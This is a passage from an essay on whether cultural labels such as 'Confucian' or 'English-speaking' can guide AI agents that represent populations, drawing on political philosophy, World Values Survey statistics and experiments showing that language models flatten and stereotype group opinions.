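Living Confucian thinkers disagree at least as much as the classics do, especially about who should have the final say in politics. In *A Confucian Constitutional Order* (2013), Jiang Qing, a scholar in mainland China, gives it to experts in the Confucian classics. He argues that a government needs three kinds of legitimacy, from Heaven, from history and culture, and from the will of the people, and that each should have its own house of parliament. Confucian scholars would sit in the first house, religious representatives and descendants of Confucius and other historical figures in the second, and the people's representatives in the third. A bill would need the support of two houses, but the scholars could veto it.

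In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), the Hong Kong political philosopher Joseph Chan argues that rulers have authority only in so far as they serve the well-being of the people they govern. He supports elections and a second chamber whose members are chosen for their virtue and experience by colleagues who know their work. He also accepts human rights, but as a fallback. People in a good family rarely insist on their rights against one another, though they need those rights if the relationship breaks down.

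The American philosopher Stephen Angle sees rights and constitutional government as more than a fallback. In *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy* (2012), he develops an argument by the twentieth-century philosopher Mou Zongsan that people cannot fully realise virtue without laws and rights that hold independently of anyone's moral judgment, and that even a sage would have to obey. Angle calls his position progressive Confucianism and thinks it obliges Confucians to oppose social arrangements, such as the subordination of women, that stop people from developing morally.

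Sungmoon Kim, a Korean political theorist, is more sceptical of rule by the virtuous. In *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016), he argues that many East Asians share Confucian habits, including respect for parents, even if they are Christians, Buddhists or atheists. In his view, a democratic state may appeal to these shared values when it makes law if citizens have equal rights and can challenge how the state interprets the values.

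Agents based on these four positions could all accurately be called Confucian, but they would act very differently in the elderly-parents case. An agent that followed Jiang Qing could defend a maintenance law that most voters wanted to repeal, if the scholars judged it essential. One based on Chan's idea of a fallback might support a legal claim that parents would use only when affection had failed. One based on Angle's work would have to consider whether the law left daughters doing unpaid care, and one based on Kim's would favor letting the public decide.

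### Who spoke for Asian values

In the 1990s, politicians and scholars argued publicly over a similar question. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, told Fareed Zakaria in a 1994 *Foreign Affairs* interview that people in Eastern societies see the individual as part of a family, and the family as part of a wider society. He said that a government should not try to provide what a family provides best, and he blamed crime, drugs and disorder in the United States partly on the expansion of individuals' right to behave as they pleased.

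Lee was more careful than many people who later cited him. He denied that there was a single Asian model, and said that by East Asia he meant countries such as China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam, as distinct from South-East Asia. But the interview's title was "Culture Is Destiny", and he became the best-known advocate of what people called Asian values.

Kim Dae-jung replied in the same journal later that year. He had led the opposition to South Korea's military rulers, who once sentenced him to death, and he became president in 1998. Kim argued that Asia had its own democratic ideas. He cited Mencius's teaching that a king holds a mandate from Heaven to govern well and that the people may overthrow him if he fails. He also pointed out that Singapore's government, which Lee had described as leaving matters to families, regulated even small details of people's lives, such as chewing gum.

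Kim's use of Mencius was selective as well. Mencius gave the people no vote and no procedure for removing a bad king, and he generally expected ministers and rival rulers to act against one. But Kim did not need to prove that Mencius was a democrat. A Korean politician who had risked his life for democracy could draw on the same tradition as Lee, so the tradition did not settle their dispute.

In his 1997 essay *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Amartya Sen objected to the idea that Asia, with about 60 per cent of the world's population, had one set of values. He found defenders of order in Asia's history, but also defenders of tolerance and freedom, such as the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar. He also found plenty of support for order in the West, and doubted that Confucius was more authoritarian than Plato or Augustine. Sen quoted Confucius's advice to be willing to offend a ruler as evidence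 that he did not recommend blind loyalty to the state.

Some of Sen's evidence depends on the translator. He used Simon Leys's version of a saying in which Confucius advises people to speak and act boldly when the state is well governed, and to act boldly but speak softly when it is not. Where Leys has "boldly", Eno has "as though in danger", which turns advice about courage into advice about caution. An agent given the saying in English would get one of these readings and no sign that the other existed.

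None of the three had authority to speak for Asia. Voters had elected Lee to govern Singapore, which is outside the Confucian cluster on the cultural map. He grew up speaking English and studied law at Cambridge, so the English-speaking label would fit him almost as well. Kim was a Catholic. Foreign readers still treated Lee's account as a report on a civilisation, much as white audiences had treated Booker T. Washington's views as those of Black Americans. Kim could reply in the same journal, but most people whom a cultural agent describes have no such opportunity.

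Singaporeans also argued about support for elderly parents. In 1995 Singapore's parliament passed the Maintenance of Parents Act, which lets people aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves seek payments from their children. A tribunal may reduce or refuse the payments if the parent abandoned, abused or neglected the child. Critics objected that a legal order could not create filial feeling. Confucius had made the related complaint that people thought being filial meant feeding their parents, though they fed their dogs and horses too.

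### A language as a name for values

"Confucian" refers to a body of thought, but "English-speaking" only identifies a language, and people have defended almost every political position in English. India and Nigeria use English in much of their public life, yet the cultural map puts them in other clusters. In practice, the label refers to a few countries with historical ties to Britain, and readers have to guess which of those countries' many traditions it is meant to represent.

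AIs that represent English speakers will often guess that they value individualism. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, contrasts the "sovereign individual" of Silicon Valley and the Judeo-Christian West with a Chinese view of people as embedded in a collective, which he traces to Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist beliefs. He admits that this contrast risks "reductive essentialism", and later notes that French and American values differ. His evidence for the Chinese side is a government rule that AI-generated content should reflect "core socialist values". This is questionable evidence of Confucian belief, since the ruling party campaigned against Confucius in the 1970s.

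The philosophers usually cited for English-speaking individualism do not fit that label very well. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that children become free of their father's rule when they grow up. But he also thought that they owe their parents honour for life, which gives the parents "a perpetual right to respect, reverence, support and compliance". How much they owe depends on the care and expense that went into raising them. Locke denied that this debt allows parents to make laws for their adult children, but that leaves open whether a legislature could make the children pay it.

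Edmund Burke, cited earlier as a defender of independent representatives, distrusted abstract rights. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He thought people learn to care about their country by first caring about the "little platoon" they belong to. Burke fits Jiang and colleagues' Confucian list much better than their liberal one.

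John Stuart Mill seems to offer the clearest argument against a maintenance law. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, and a son who spends all his wages on himself does not obviously harm his mother. But Mill also thought society could compel some positive acts, such as giving evidence in court, and could punish a man whose extravagance left him unable to support his family. Mill's argument about fathers may not apply to sons, because a parent chooses to have a family and a child does not.

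Religious conservatives in the same countries often start from scripture. The Bible commands people to honour their father and mother, and the First Letter to Timothy calls anyone who fails to provide for relatives "worse than an infidel". Some conservatives might welcome a law that enforced this duty. Others would object that care for the old belongs to families and churches, and that the state weakens both when it takes over.

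Indigenous peoples in these countries have further reasons to reject the label. Many speak English because schools punished children for using their own languages. Their ideas of family may also differ from those in the proposed law. In the Māori practice of *whāngai*, relatives such as grandparents may bring up a child, so a duty owed only to parents could exclude the person who raised the child. In Australia, officials took many Aboriginal children from their families until about 1970. Exempting children whose parents had abandoned them might therefore penalise a mother whose child the state had taken.

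The law in English-speaking countries has never been consistently individualist either. The English Poor Relief Act of 1601 required adult children with sufficient means to support parents who were poor and unable to work, and this duty lasted until 1948. Ontario's Family Law Act requires capable adults to support a needy parent who cared for them, which is close to Locke's view. In 2012 a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld an order for a son to pay about $93,000 for his mother's nursing care. The statute covered poor parents and exempted children who could not afford to pay or whose parents had abandoned them for ten years of their childhood. The "Confucian" and "English-speaking" agents might have compromised on nearly the same terms, which Pennsylvania's legislators reached without negotiating with a Confucian counterpart.

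### Two agents for each label

A designer could therefore find respectable sources for either of two descriptions of each label. These four are invented, but a scholar could defend each of them.

| Label | Value description | Main sources | Position on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian, version 1 | Serving one's parents is the greatest duty and the root of other virtues. Society depends on people fulfilling their family roles, so neglect of a parent is a serious wrong. | You Ruo and Mencius on filial duty; imperial law | For |
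| Confucian, version 2 | Care without respect is not filial. Punishment teaches people to avoid penalties, while good example teaches them shame. Rulers should prevent lawsuits and ensure that families can afford to look after their old people. | Confucius on punishment and lawsuits; Mencius on livelihoods | Against |
| English-speaking, version 1 | Adults run their own lives, and the state may use force only to prevent harm. People owe support to the children they chose to have, but nobody chooses their parents. | Locke on adult freedom; Mill on harm | Against |
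| English-speaking, version 2 | Parents who raised their children have a lasting right to support. Families should help their own members before asking their neighbours to pay. | Locke on honouring parents; Burke; the Poor Relief Act | For |

Version 1 of the Confucian description has strong historical support. The Tang Code, the Chinese legal code of 653, set a penalty of two years' penal servitude for children who failed to provide properly for their parents. Version 2 has equally strong support in the words of Confucius. He says that people governed by punishments will evade them and feel no shame, and that the important thing in hearing lawsuits is to make them unnecessary. When told of a man who testified that his father had stolen a sheep, he replies that upright fathers and sons cover up for each other. A law that invites a mother to sue her son would conflict with most of these sayings.

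Mencius adds an economic argument to version 2. He told rulers to ensure that people had enough land and food to support their parents before expecting good conduct. He also praised King Wen, a founder of the Zhou dynasty, for giving priority to widows, widowers, orphans and old people without children. An agent given this description might propose a public pension without mentioning a duty on children.

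If the two version 1 agents meet, the Confucian supports the law and the English speaker opposes it, as expected. If the two version 2 agents meet, the sides are reversed. In the other two pairings, the agents agree, either for the law or against it. Under the bargaining rule from the previous section, with one seat each and a cap between 0 and 10 per cent of income, the agents would settle on 5 per cent if they disagreed, 10 per cent if both favoured the law and zero if both opposed it. A child who earns £30,000 would owe £1,500, £3,000 or nothing, depending on which paragraphs the designer had pasted in.

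A longer description that included both versions would be more accurate, but it would leave the choice between them to the underlying model.

### Whether a common core remains

Defenders of cultural labels can reply that all this disagreement takes place within limits. On this view, Confucians argue about how to honour their parents but not whether to. Someone who thought that adult children owed their parents nothing would have left the tradition, just as chess players can disagree about openings but not about how the bishop moves.

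Confucian thinkers do largely agree on the duty itself. Confucius, Mencius and the *Xunzi* chapter all call for children to give their parents respectful care, and the modern theorists accept the value even where they limit its authority. A "Confucian" agent that treated a mother's hunger as no concern of her son's would misrepresent nearly everyone in the tradition. But that agent would also contradict Locke and the First Letter to Timothy, so the duty does not distinguish the Confucian label from the English-speaking one. It also doesn't settle the legal question, because both versions of the Confucian description include it.

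A proposed core that better distinguishes Confucians from other people also leaves out more Confucians. One example is the idea that family comes before the state. The story of the stolen sheep supports it, but the *Xunzi* chapter puts rightness above the father, and the Tang Code, which generally protected relatives who concealed one another's crimes, made an exception for treason.

The label "English-speaking" has a similar problem. Locke, Burke and Mill would probably agree that rulers should be subject to law and that adults need not obey their parents. Angle, a Confucian, also puts rulers under law. Many Indigenous people would add that settler governments denied them these protections for generations, and that their own claims rest on treaties, kinship and land. The principle that adults need not obey their parents also doesn't settle whether they must support them. For more than three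 centuries, in a country proud of its liberties, English magistrates enforced the Poor Relief Act, which required children with sufficient means to support their poor parents.

The reply is more convincing if the core is a matter of emphasis rather than doctrine. Confucian authors repeatedly discuss children's duties, while Mill says far more about what parents owe. One might therefore expect Confucian societies to be readier to enforce children's duties, and current law partly supports this. Mainland China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all have legal duties of support between parents and adult children, whereas England, Australia and New Zealand do not.

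But France and Germany also make adult children support needy parents, though Germany has exempted most of them since 2020 by setting a high income threshold. Hong Kong, which is in the Confucian cluster, has no such general duty. One explanation is that the first four East Asian legal systems, like those of France and Germany, rest on civil codes that set out family obligations in detail, while Hong Kong inherited English common law. Legal history fits these examples better than Confucianism does. But it does not explain why Singapore, another common-law system, passed its own act, or why Ontario and Pennsylvania have similar laws.

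What a tradition emphasizes can still guide which topics an agent raises. A "Confucian" agent has good reason to bring up children's duties to their parents early, and to ask whether a proposal would ensure that parents are respected as well as fed. It has no comparable reason to treat voting for the law as the Confucian position.

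## What surveys show about differences within and between cultures

Texts show which positions a tradition can support, but researchers need surveys to learn how many people hold each one. In a question close to the elderly-parents case, interviewers for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey asked people whether they agreed that "adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". In mainland China 98 per cent of respondents agreed, compared with 25.5 per cent in Japan, although the cultural map puts both countries in the Confucian cluster.

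A gap this wide is unusual. On most values, people within a country differ from one another far more than country averages do. How much an agent can infer about people from their cultural label depends on how large the differences between countries are relative to the differences within them.

### Splitting the variation

Statisticians measure how much people differ by the variance, which is the average squared distance between each person's score and the overall average. Its square root is the standard deviation. When the people come from several countries, the variance divides exactly into two parts:

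total variance = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*σ*<sub>j</sub>² + Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>(*μ*<sub>j</sub> − *μ*)²

Here *w*<sub>j</sub> is country *j*'s share of the people, *σ*<sub>j</sub> is its standard deviation, *μ*<sub>j</sub> is its average and *μ* is the overall average. The first sum is the variation within countries and the second is the variation between them. Dividing the second sum by the total gives the between-group share. It would be 0 if every country had the same average, and 1 if everyone within each country gave the same answer but answers differed between countries.

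Suppose two countries with equal populations score 50 and 60, on average, on a 100-point scale of duty towards parents, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. The averages are half a standard deviation apart. The variance within countries is 20², or 400. Each country's average is 5 points from the overall average of 55, so the variance between countries is 5², or 25. Differences between the countries therefore account for 25 of the total variance of 425, or 5.9 per cent.

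If the scores follow a bell curve in both countries, the two curves overlap by about 80 per cent. About 31 per cent of people in the lower country score above the higher country's average. If one person is drawn at random from each country, the one from the lower country has the higher score 36 per cent of the time. Someone guessing a person's country from their score would be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

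The two countries' averages would have to be one standard deviation apart for the between-group share to reach 20 per cent. Even then, a person chosen at random from the lower-scoring country would score higher than one chosen at random from the other country about 24 per cent of the time.

### How large the between-group share is

The oldest estimates come from Hofstede's survey, the source of the dimension scores that many cultural agents use. *Does Country Equate with Culture* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) reports Hofstede's 1980 finding that country accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variance in answers. Gerhart and Fang reanalysed his data in 2005 and got between 1 and 7 per cent.

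Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies using Hofstede's framework, covering 32 countries and regions and four of his dimensions. They found that about 80 per cent of the variation was within countries. Quartz's *Why you shouldn’t identify your colleagues with their home country* gives the between-group share as 16 to 21 per cent.

The difference between 4 and 20 per cent may come more from the method than from the people surveyed. Suppose that 5 per cent of the variation in answers to one question lies between countries, 35 per cent comes from lasting differences between people in the same country, and 60 per cent is noise, such as a misheard question. Averaging each person's answers to four such questions cuts the noise from 60 to 15, which reduces the total variation from 100 to 55. The between-country share therefore rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent (5 out of 55) without any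 change in people's values.

Taras and colleagues average much more heavily than this. Each of their data points is a whole sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, so averaging removes most individual differences before the comparison starts. However, differences in how the original studies recruited people can add variation within countries that has little to do with values. Their figure of 80 per cent therefore applies to samples, and the within-country share among individuals is probably higher.

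They also sorted the samples in other ways, and suggest that it may be better to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes, or of free and oppressed societies, than of countries. Grouping people by profession or class is an alternative to national labels. But political freedom depends mostly on the country, so a label such as "free society" still groups people largely by where they live.

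Schwartz's values give a similar picture. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, used three datasets that measured values differently:

- students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people)
- representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359 people)
- World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries (84,887 people)

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Fischer and Schwartz also tested whether this consensus arose because people rate themselves against their neighbours, and ruled that out. Such comparisons could hide real differences between countries, since a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country might report being average.

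Conformity was the only type of value whose pattern made it a good candidate for being shared by members of a culture. Schwartz's measure of conformity includes honouring parents and elders, so an agent should learn more than usual from a country's name in the elderly-parents case. A designer who tested cultural agents only on this case would overestimate how well labels work elsewhere.

More recent studies compare whole sets of answers. Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead (2019) calculated how much groups overlap on values, moral attitudes and trust, using data from 86,272 people. They grouped the same people by country, religion, gender, age, education and income, and found that pairs of groups were on average more than 90 per cent similar.

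Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) adapted a measure from population genetics, the fixation index, to calculate the cultural distance between countries. For one survey question, *H*<sub>S</sub> is the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers, averaged over the countries, and *H*<sub>T</sub> is the same chance when everyone is pooled. The index is (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>S</sub>)/*H*<sub>T</sub>. In the invented groups A and B from the first section, *H*<sub>S</sub> is 0.75 and *H*<sub>T</sub> is 0.7625, so the distance is only 0.016. Because the index depends on how often each answer is given, it would distinguish a country where everyone is lukewarm from one where people are split between the extremes, even if their averages were equal.

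Muthukrishna and colleagues used the index to turn World Values Survey answers into scales of distance from the United States and from China. They found that distance from the United States predicted other psychological differences, and that regions within the United States were relatively similar to one another. But two countries equally far from the United States may be just as far from each other, so "non-Western" describes neither well.

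Research using the same index gives some support to national labels. Cindel White, Muthukrishna and Ara Norenzayan (2021) applied it to religious groups in 88 countries. People who shared a religion had more similar values, even across borders, but sharing a country predicted similarity more strongly. Sen's point that people belong to many groups at once still holds, but a designer who grouped people by religion instead of country would probably lose information.

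### The case for national averages

Hofstede replied to his critics that his scores apply only to nations, and that a fair comparison needs matched samples of people with similar jobs in each country. Matching makes it easier to isolate the effect of country, but as Taras and colleagues point out, it removes differences in occupation, age and education that also shape values.

Michael Minkov and Hofstede (2012) tested whether nations are natural units. They used a statistical procedure to group 299 regions in 28 countries by their average values, without regard to borders. The regions overwhelmingly grouped with others from their own country. If national borders did not reflect cultural differences, regions near a border should often have grouped with neighbours across it.

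This result is compatible with a small between-group share. Suppose that regions of the same country don't really differ in the two-country example. If researchers interviewed 100 people in a region, the regional average would be accurate to within about 2 points either way. The national averages are 10 points apart, so a regional average from the lower country would almost never exceed one from the higher country, even though individuals in the two countries overlapped by 80 per cent. Minkov and Hofstede are therefore right that countries differ, but we can infer little about a person from their country, as Taras and colleagues argue.

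Inglehart and Welzel defend averages on similar grounds. Random errors in individual answers cancel out in a large sample, so a national average can be much more reliable than any of the answers behind it. They also cite the stability of countries' relative positions, noted in the first section, and the close relationship between a country's average self-expression values and how democratic it is. An average that measured nothing would be unlikely to show either pattern, though the relationship with democracy doesn't settle whether the values produce democracy or democracy produces the values.

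Small differences in averages can also have large effects on what a society does. In the two-country example, suppose people vote for a maintenance law if they score above 55. The law gets 40 per cent of the vote in the lower-scoring country and 60 per cent in the higher-scoring one. The difference is proportionally larger at the extremes. Only 2.3 per cent of people in the lower-scoring country score above 90, compared with 6.7 per cent in the other, so a campaign for a strict law would find almost three times as many devoted supporters there.

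*Examining the impact of Culture's Consequences* (Taras, Kirkman and Steel, 2010) found that values were more strongly related to outcomes in "tight" countries, where norms are strict and people tolerate little deviation. The relationship was also stronger for men than for women, and for older and better-educated people. A forecast based on values may therefore be least reliable for some of the people most affected by a law on family care.

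### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 United States census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less likely to be literate than native-born people. The state-level pattern arose because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the native-born population could read.

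An agent that assumes a particular user holds their country's average opinion commits this fallacy in its simplest form. In the two-country example, an agent that knew nothing about a person would guess the overall average and typically miss by about 20.6 points. Knowing the person's country would reduce the error only to 20 points, so the agent would still have little basis for telling a woman in the country with the higher average what she owes her mother.

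Robinson's case is subtler because it concerns a relationship between two variables. Even if countries with generous pensions showed less support for a duty to parents, Koreans with good pensions might support that duty more than Koreans without them, because they expect to need less from their own children. An agent that has data only on how values correlate across countries can't infer what widows, carers or rich people in any one country think.

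Designers can still use an average to compare populations on the same question or to forecast a vote. An agent can also report the average, as long as it makes clear that the figure is an average. But a negotiator that speaks for a whole population needs more than this, even though it makes no claim about any individual, because the clauses it accepts apply to individuals. Before it concedes that children may provide care instead of paying, for example, it needs to know what the people who would provide the care think, and the national average doesn't contain that information.

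Designers could at least check whether a population shares a single position before giving one to its agent. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) do this in *Carefully Considering Culture*, where they use cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to compare language models with survey respondents. They calculate how closely each pair of respondents agrees across a set of questions, then see how much of that agreement a single shared pattern explains. If it explains little, the group has no single position for an agent to represent.

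The method disadvantages people who hold minority views within a culture. It gives each respondent a "competence" score based on how well they agree with the shared pattern, then weights their answers by that score when it estimates the consensus. A daughter who disagreed with most of her neighbours about care would count as less competent in her own culture and have less influence on the result.

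### Differences within the Confucian cluster

Answers to the survey's question about long-term care show how much societies under the same cluster label can differ. The table's figures for mainland China, South Korea and Taiwan come from the World Values Survey's data files. The Japanese figure comes from Dentsu (2021), an advertising group whose research institute takes part in the survey. Those for Malaysia and Singapore come from The Straits Times' *Singapore still conservative on moral, sexuality issues but more liberal since 2002* (2021). The newspaper describes them as strong agreement, but its figure for China matches the share who agreed at all, strongly or not. The British figure comes from a nearly identical question in a separate household survey, Understanding Society's *Adult children should care for parents*, and leaves out people who gave no answer.

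| Country | Agree that adult children have this duty | In the Confucian cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 98% | Yes |
| Malaysia | 82% | No |
| Singapore | 81% | No |
| Taiwan | 75% | Yes |
| South Korea | 58% | Yes |
| Great Britain | 44% | No |
| Japan | 25.5% | Yes |

Japan ranked 73rd of 77 countries. On a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly), South Korea's average is one point from China's and a third of a point from Britain's. Muthukrishna's index, calculated for this question alone, puts South Korea at a distance of 0.15 from China and 0.01 from Britain. With China, Taiwan and South Korea weighted equally, the between-group share is about 24 per cent, and including Japan would probably raise it. This question matters most for a "Confucian" agent in this case, though one question can't show that the cluster is useless in general.

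A designer who averaged the four Confucian members would get 64 per cent agreement if they were weighted equally and about 91 per cent if they were weighted by population. Either figure would badly misrepresent Japan. Averages also hide that Taiwan has more people than South Korea who agree with the duty, but also slightly more who disagree (13 per cent compared with 10), because nearly a third of South Koreans chose neither.

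The law is no better a guide to these opinions than the cultural label. Japan has a law requiring people to support their parents financially, but only a quarter of people there accept a duty to care for them. In Great Britain, more than two-fifths accept that duty, although England has no such law. Paying for a parent and caring for one are different duties, but an agent that inferred opinions about care from the law would be wrong in both countries.

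Some studies give each country a single score instead. Jeripity Venkata's individualism scores, which the first section used as the benchmark for the models' advice, run from 1 to 5. China scored 2.55, South Korea 3.33, the United States 3.52 and Japan 4.07, so the most and least individualist of the four, Japan and China, are both in the Confucian cluster.

Each score is the simple average of five items, which the study describes as measuring deference to authority, gender roles, attitudes to divorce, obedience and religion. But except for the religion item, the question numbers it lists match different questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire. The table shows what those questions were about and how the four countries scored.

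| A higher score means | China | South Korea | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence in the government | 1.00 | 3.19 | 4.10 | 3.45 |
| Less confidence in universities | 1.59 | 3.13 | 3.46 | 3.10 |
| Less welcome for greater respect for authority | 2.11 | 3.67 | 2.10 | 5.00 |
| More disagreement that men make better business executives | 3.08 | 2.65 | 4.65 | 3.82 |
| Religion is less important | 4.99 | 4.01 | 3.28 | 5.00 |
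| Average | 2.55 | 3.33 | 3.52 | 4.07 |

Other evidence suggests that the questionnaire's wording is correct, rather than the study's labels. Japan has the highest possible score on the item the study labels "divorce", and Dentsu reports that only 1.9 per cent of Japanese respondents welcomed greater respect for authority, the lowest figure in 77 countries. The World Values Survey's data file for the United States also labels that item "respect for authority", and its data file for China labels the item the study calls "gender" as "confidence in universities".

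These questions are a strange way to measure individualism, because a person can distrust the government and still expect to obey her parents. *Inglehart's values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, lists respect for authority under the map's traditional axis, not its self-expression axis.

The ordering also depends heavily on which items are included. Without the authority item, the United States (3.87) scores just above Japan (3.84). Without the item on executives, South Korea (3.50) passes the United States (3.24). If both confidence items are left out, China, South Korea and the United States all score between 3.3 and 3.5, and China scores as slightly more individualist than the United States. China's low overall score therefore comes mostly from its respondents' confidence in their government and universities.

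The study is also wrong to treat 5.00 as the highest score a country could possibly get. If it were, Japan's 5.00 would mean that every respondent there thought greater respect for authority was a bad thing, but 1.9 per cent called it good. Jeripity Venkata seems to have rescaled the scores so that the lowest and highest countries set the ends of the scale, in which case a 5 shows only that a country scored highest among those compared.

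This also weakens the study's findings about language models. If the scores don't measure individualism, they can't show that models' advice is too individualist or that it stereotypes Japanese users. The tests that ask models the cultural map's own questions don't depend on these scores, so they remain the better evidence of a Western lean.

Other indices rank the countries differently again. On the individualism index mentioned in the first section, Japan was just below the United States, and South Korea was well below both. *Family policy from a global perspective* reports that South Korea and Japan are among the leading countries on an autonomy index, also drawn from the World Values Survey. Designers can find a published score that makes South Korea look more or less individualist, and few users of the resulting agent would know which score the designers had chosen.

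People within each country also disagree. *Moral beliefs about filial support, work and gender in Japan* analysed answers from 8,636 people and identified three ideals of care for older people. In one, eldest sons are responsible for making sure their parents get care, daughters provide most of that care, and men earn the money. An agent told only that a quarter of Japanese people accept the duty of care would not know whether those people had this arrangement in mind.

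An undated survey from the Institute of Statistical Mathematics asked people in Singapore whether children should help their old parents or parents should look after themselves. At least 90 per cent of Malay respondents chose help from children, compared with 81.5 per cent of Chinese respondents. Most Malays in Singapore are Muslim, so strong support for filial duty does not by itself show that a group is Confucian.

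### Reasons, intensity and trade-offs

Surveys seldom record the reasons for people's answers. Dentsu suggests that few Japanese people accept a duty of long-term care because professional services have become more available. If so, they may feel as much for their parents as people elsewhere do but no longer think that children have to provide the care themselves. About 99 per cent of Japanese people call family important. An agent that took the low acceptance of this duty as evidence of weak family ties might trade away support for elderly people that the population wanted to keep.

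Answers can also be hard to interpret when people avoid choosing. Dentsu notes that many Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with the duty of care, so not everyone outside the 25.5 per cent opposed it. Asked whether to put the environment or economic growth first, 32.6 per cent of Japanese respondents said they didn't know, the highest figure of any country.

Surveys measure only roughly how strongly people hold a value. In China 62 per cent of respondents agreed strongly with the duty of care, compared with 21 per cent in Taiwan and 9.5 per cent in South Korea. Some of this gap may reflect how readily people choose the strongest option, or what they think an interviewer wants to hear. Agreeing strongly also requires no sacrifice. A man who agrees strongly may still refuse to give up a tenth of his income, while his sister, who chose "neither", already spends her weekends at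 their mother's flat.

Negotiators most need to know what people would give up, and the World Values Survey covers this only for a few broad pairs of values. In Japan, 82.3 per cent chose security over freedom, and 57.2 per cent chose freedom over equality. These answers show which value people would keep if they had to lose the other entirely, but not how much of one they would exchange for a little more of the other, which is what parties usually bargain about.

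Researchers can measure such exchanges with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent chooses several times between two packages whose features vary at random, such as a cap of 5 or 10 per cent of a child's income and a state pension increase of £10 or £20 a week. If the higher cap makes people 8 percentage points less likely to choose a package and the extra £10 makes them 8 points more likely, the two roughly balance on average. That average could hide the difference between a son who would pay anything to avoid providing care and a daughter who would rather have the money, unless researchers recruited enough carers to report carers' choices separately.

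## Experiments on what models do when told to speak for a culture

Even a designer with good survey data needs a language model to argue from it, and many designers give the model little more than a cultural label. Researchers have tested how models respond to such labels by comparing their answers with people's. Models often get a group's average opinion wrong, and they usually understate how much its members' opinions differ. Methods that correct the average can leave the answers as uniform as before.

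### Insiders, outsiders and models

The best-known early experiment used groups within the United States rather than national cultures. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of each group answered questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four language models to answer the same questions from a member's perspective. They compared about 100 free-text answers from each source, looking at wording and meaning as well as the position taken. The models, run in mid-2023 and all long superseded, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models.

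Each question gave 24 comparisons, one for each combination of six similarity measures and four models. Asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers for a White person that were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. Results were more mixed on two political questions, where the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 for a person with impaired vision and 15 for a White person. On narrow tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the label made little difference to the answers.

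When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. Blind people have views on immigration for the same sorts of reasons as anyone else, but a sighted outsider might imagine that blindness shapes all their opinions. A "Confucian" agent that brought ancestors into an argument about tax rates would make a similar mistake.

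Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Text on the internet seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns what "a blind person" thinks mainly from passages that use the phrase, and outsiders write many of those. The problem is probably worse for "Confucian" than for most labels, because few people in Seoul or Osaka call themselves Confucian, while foreign commentators often describe them that way.

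The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to use only three of five possible positions. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which discourages unusual answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

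Designers who only want a wider range of ideas may not need identity labels. Wang and colleagues got at least as many distinct ideas from prompts based on random personal details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, as from prompts based on race or gender. They also predicted that newer models would keep both faults if developers trained them the same way.

### Pulling individuals towards their group

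Later experiments support much of that prediction. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with those of 1,000 survey respondents. The models answered first with no information about the respondent, then with a profile of the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social status and immigration status. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers and the respondent's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The profile raised accuracy for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. Accuracy for the newest model, GPT-5.1, rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

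To see where the gains came from, Zhong and colleagues calculated a homogenisation rate, which is how often a model's answers were closer than the respondent's own to the typical answers of the respondent's group, such as people in the same age band. Another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer than the respondent about half the time. With a profile, the five models that became more accurate were closer 55 to 83 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 81 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, the rates for these five models were reliably lower, so the models were responding to the groups in the profile and not only choosing safe answers.

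Larger models did this more often. The rate rose from 28 per cent in the small version of Llama 3.1 to 55 per cent in the large one, and from 69 to 83 per cent in Qwen2.5.

A high rate does not prove prejudice. Anyone who knows only six facts about a stranger will make the smallest errors by guessing that the stranger holds the opinions typical of similar people. The harm comes when someone treats that guess as the stranger's own opinion. An agent speaking for the daughter who looks after her mother would then give her the opinions of an average woman of her age and education, even though her opinion is worth hearing because of her situation.

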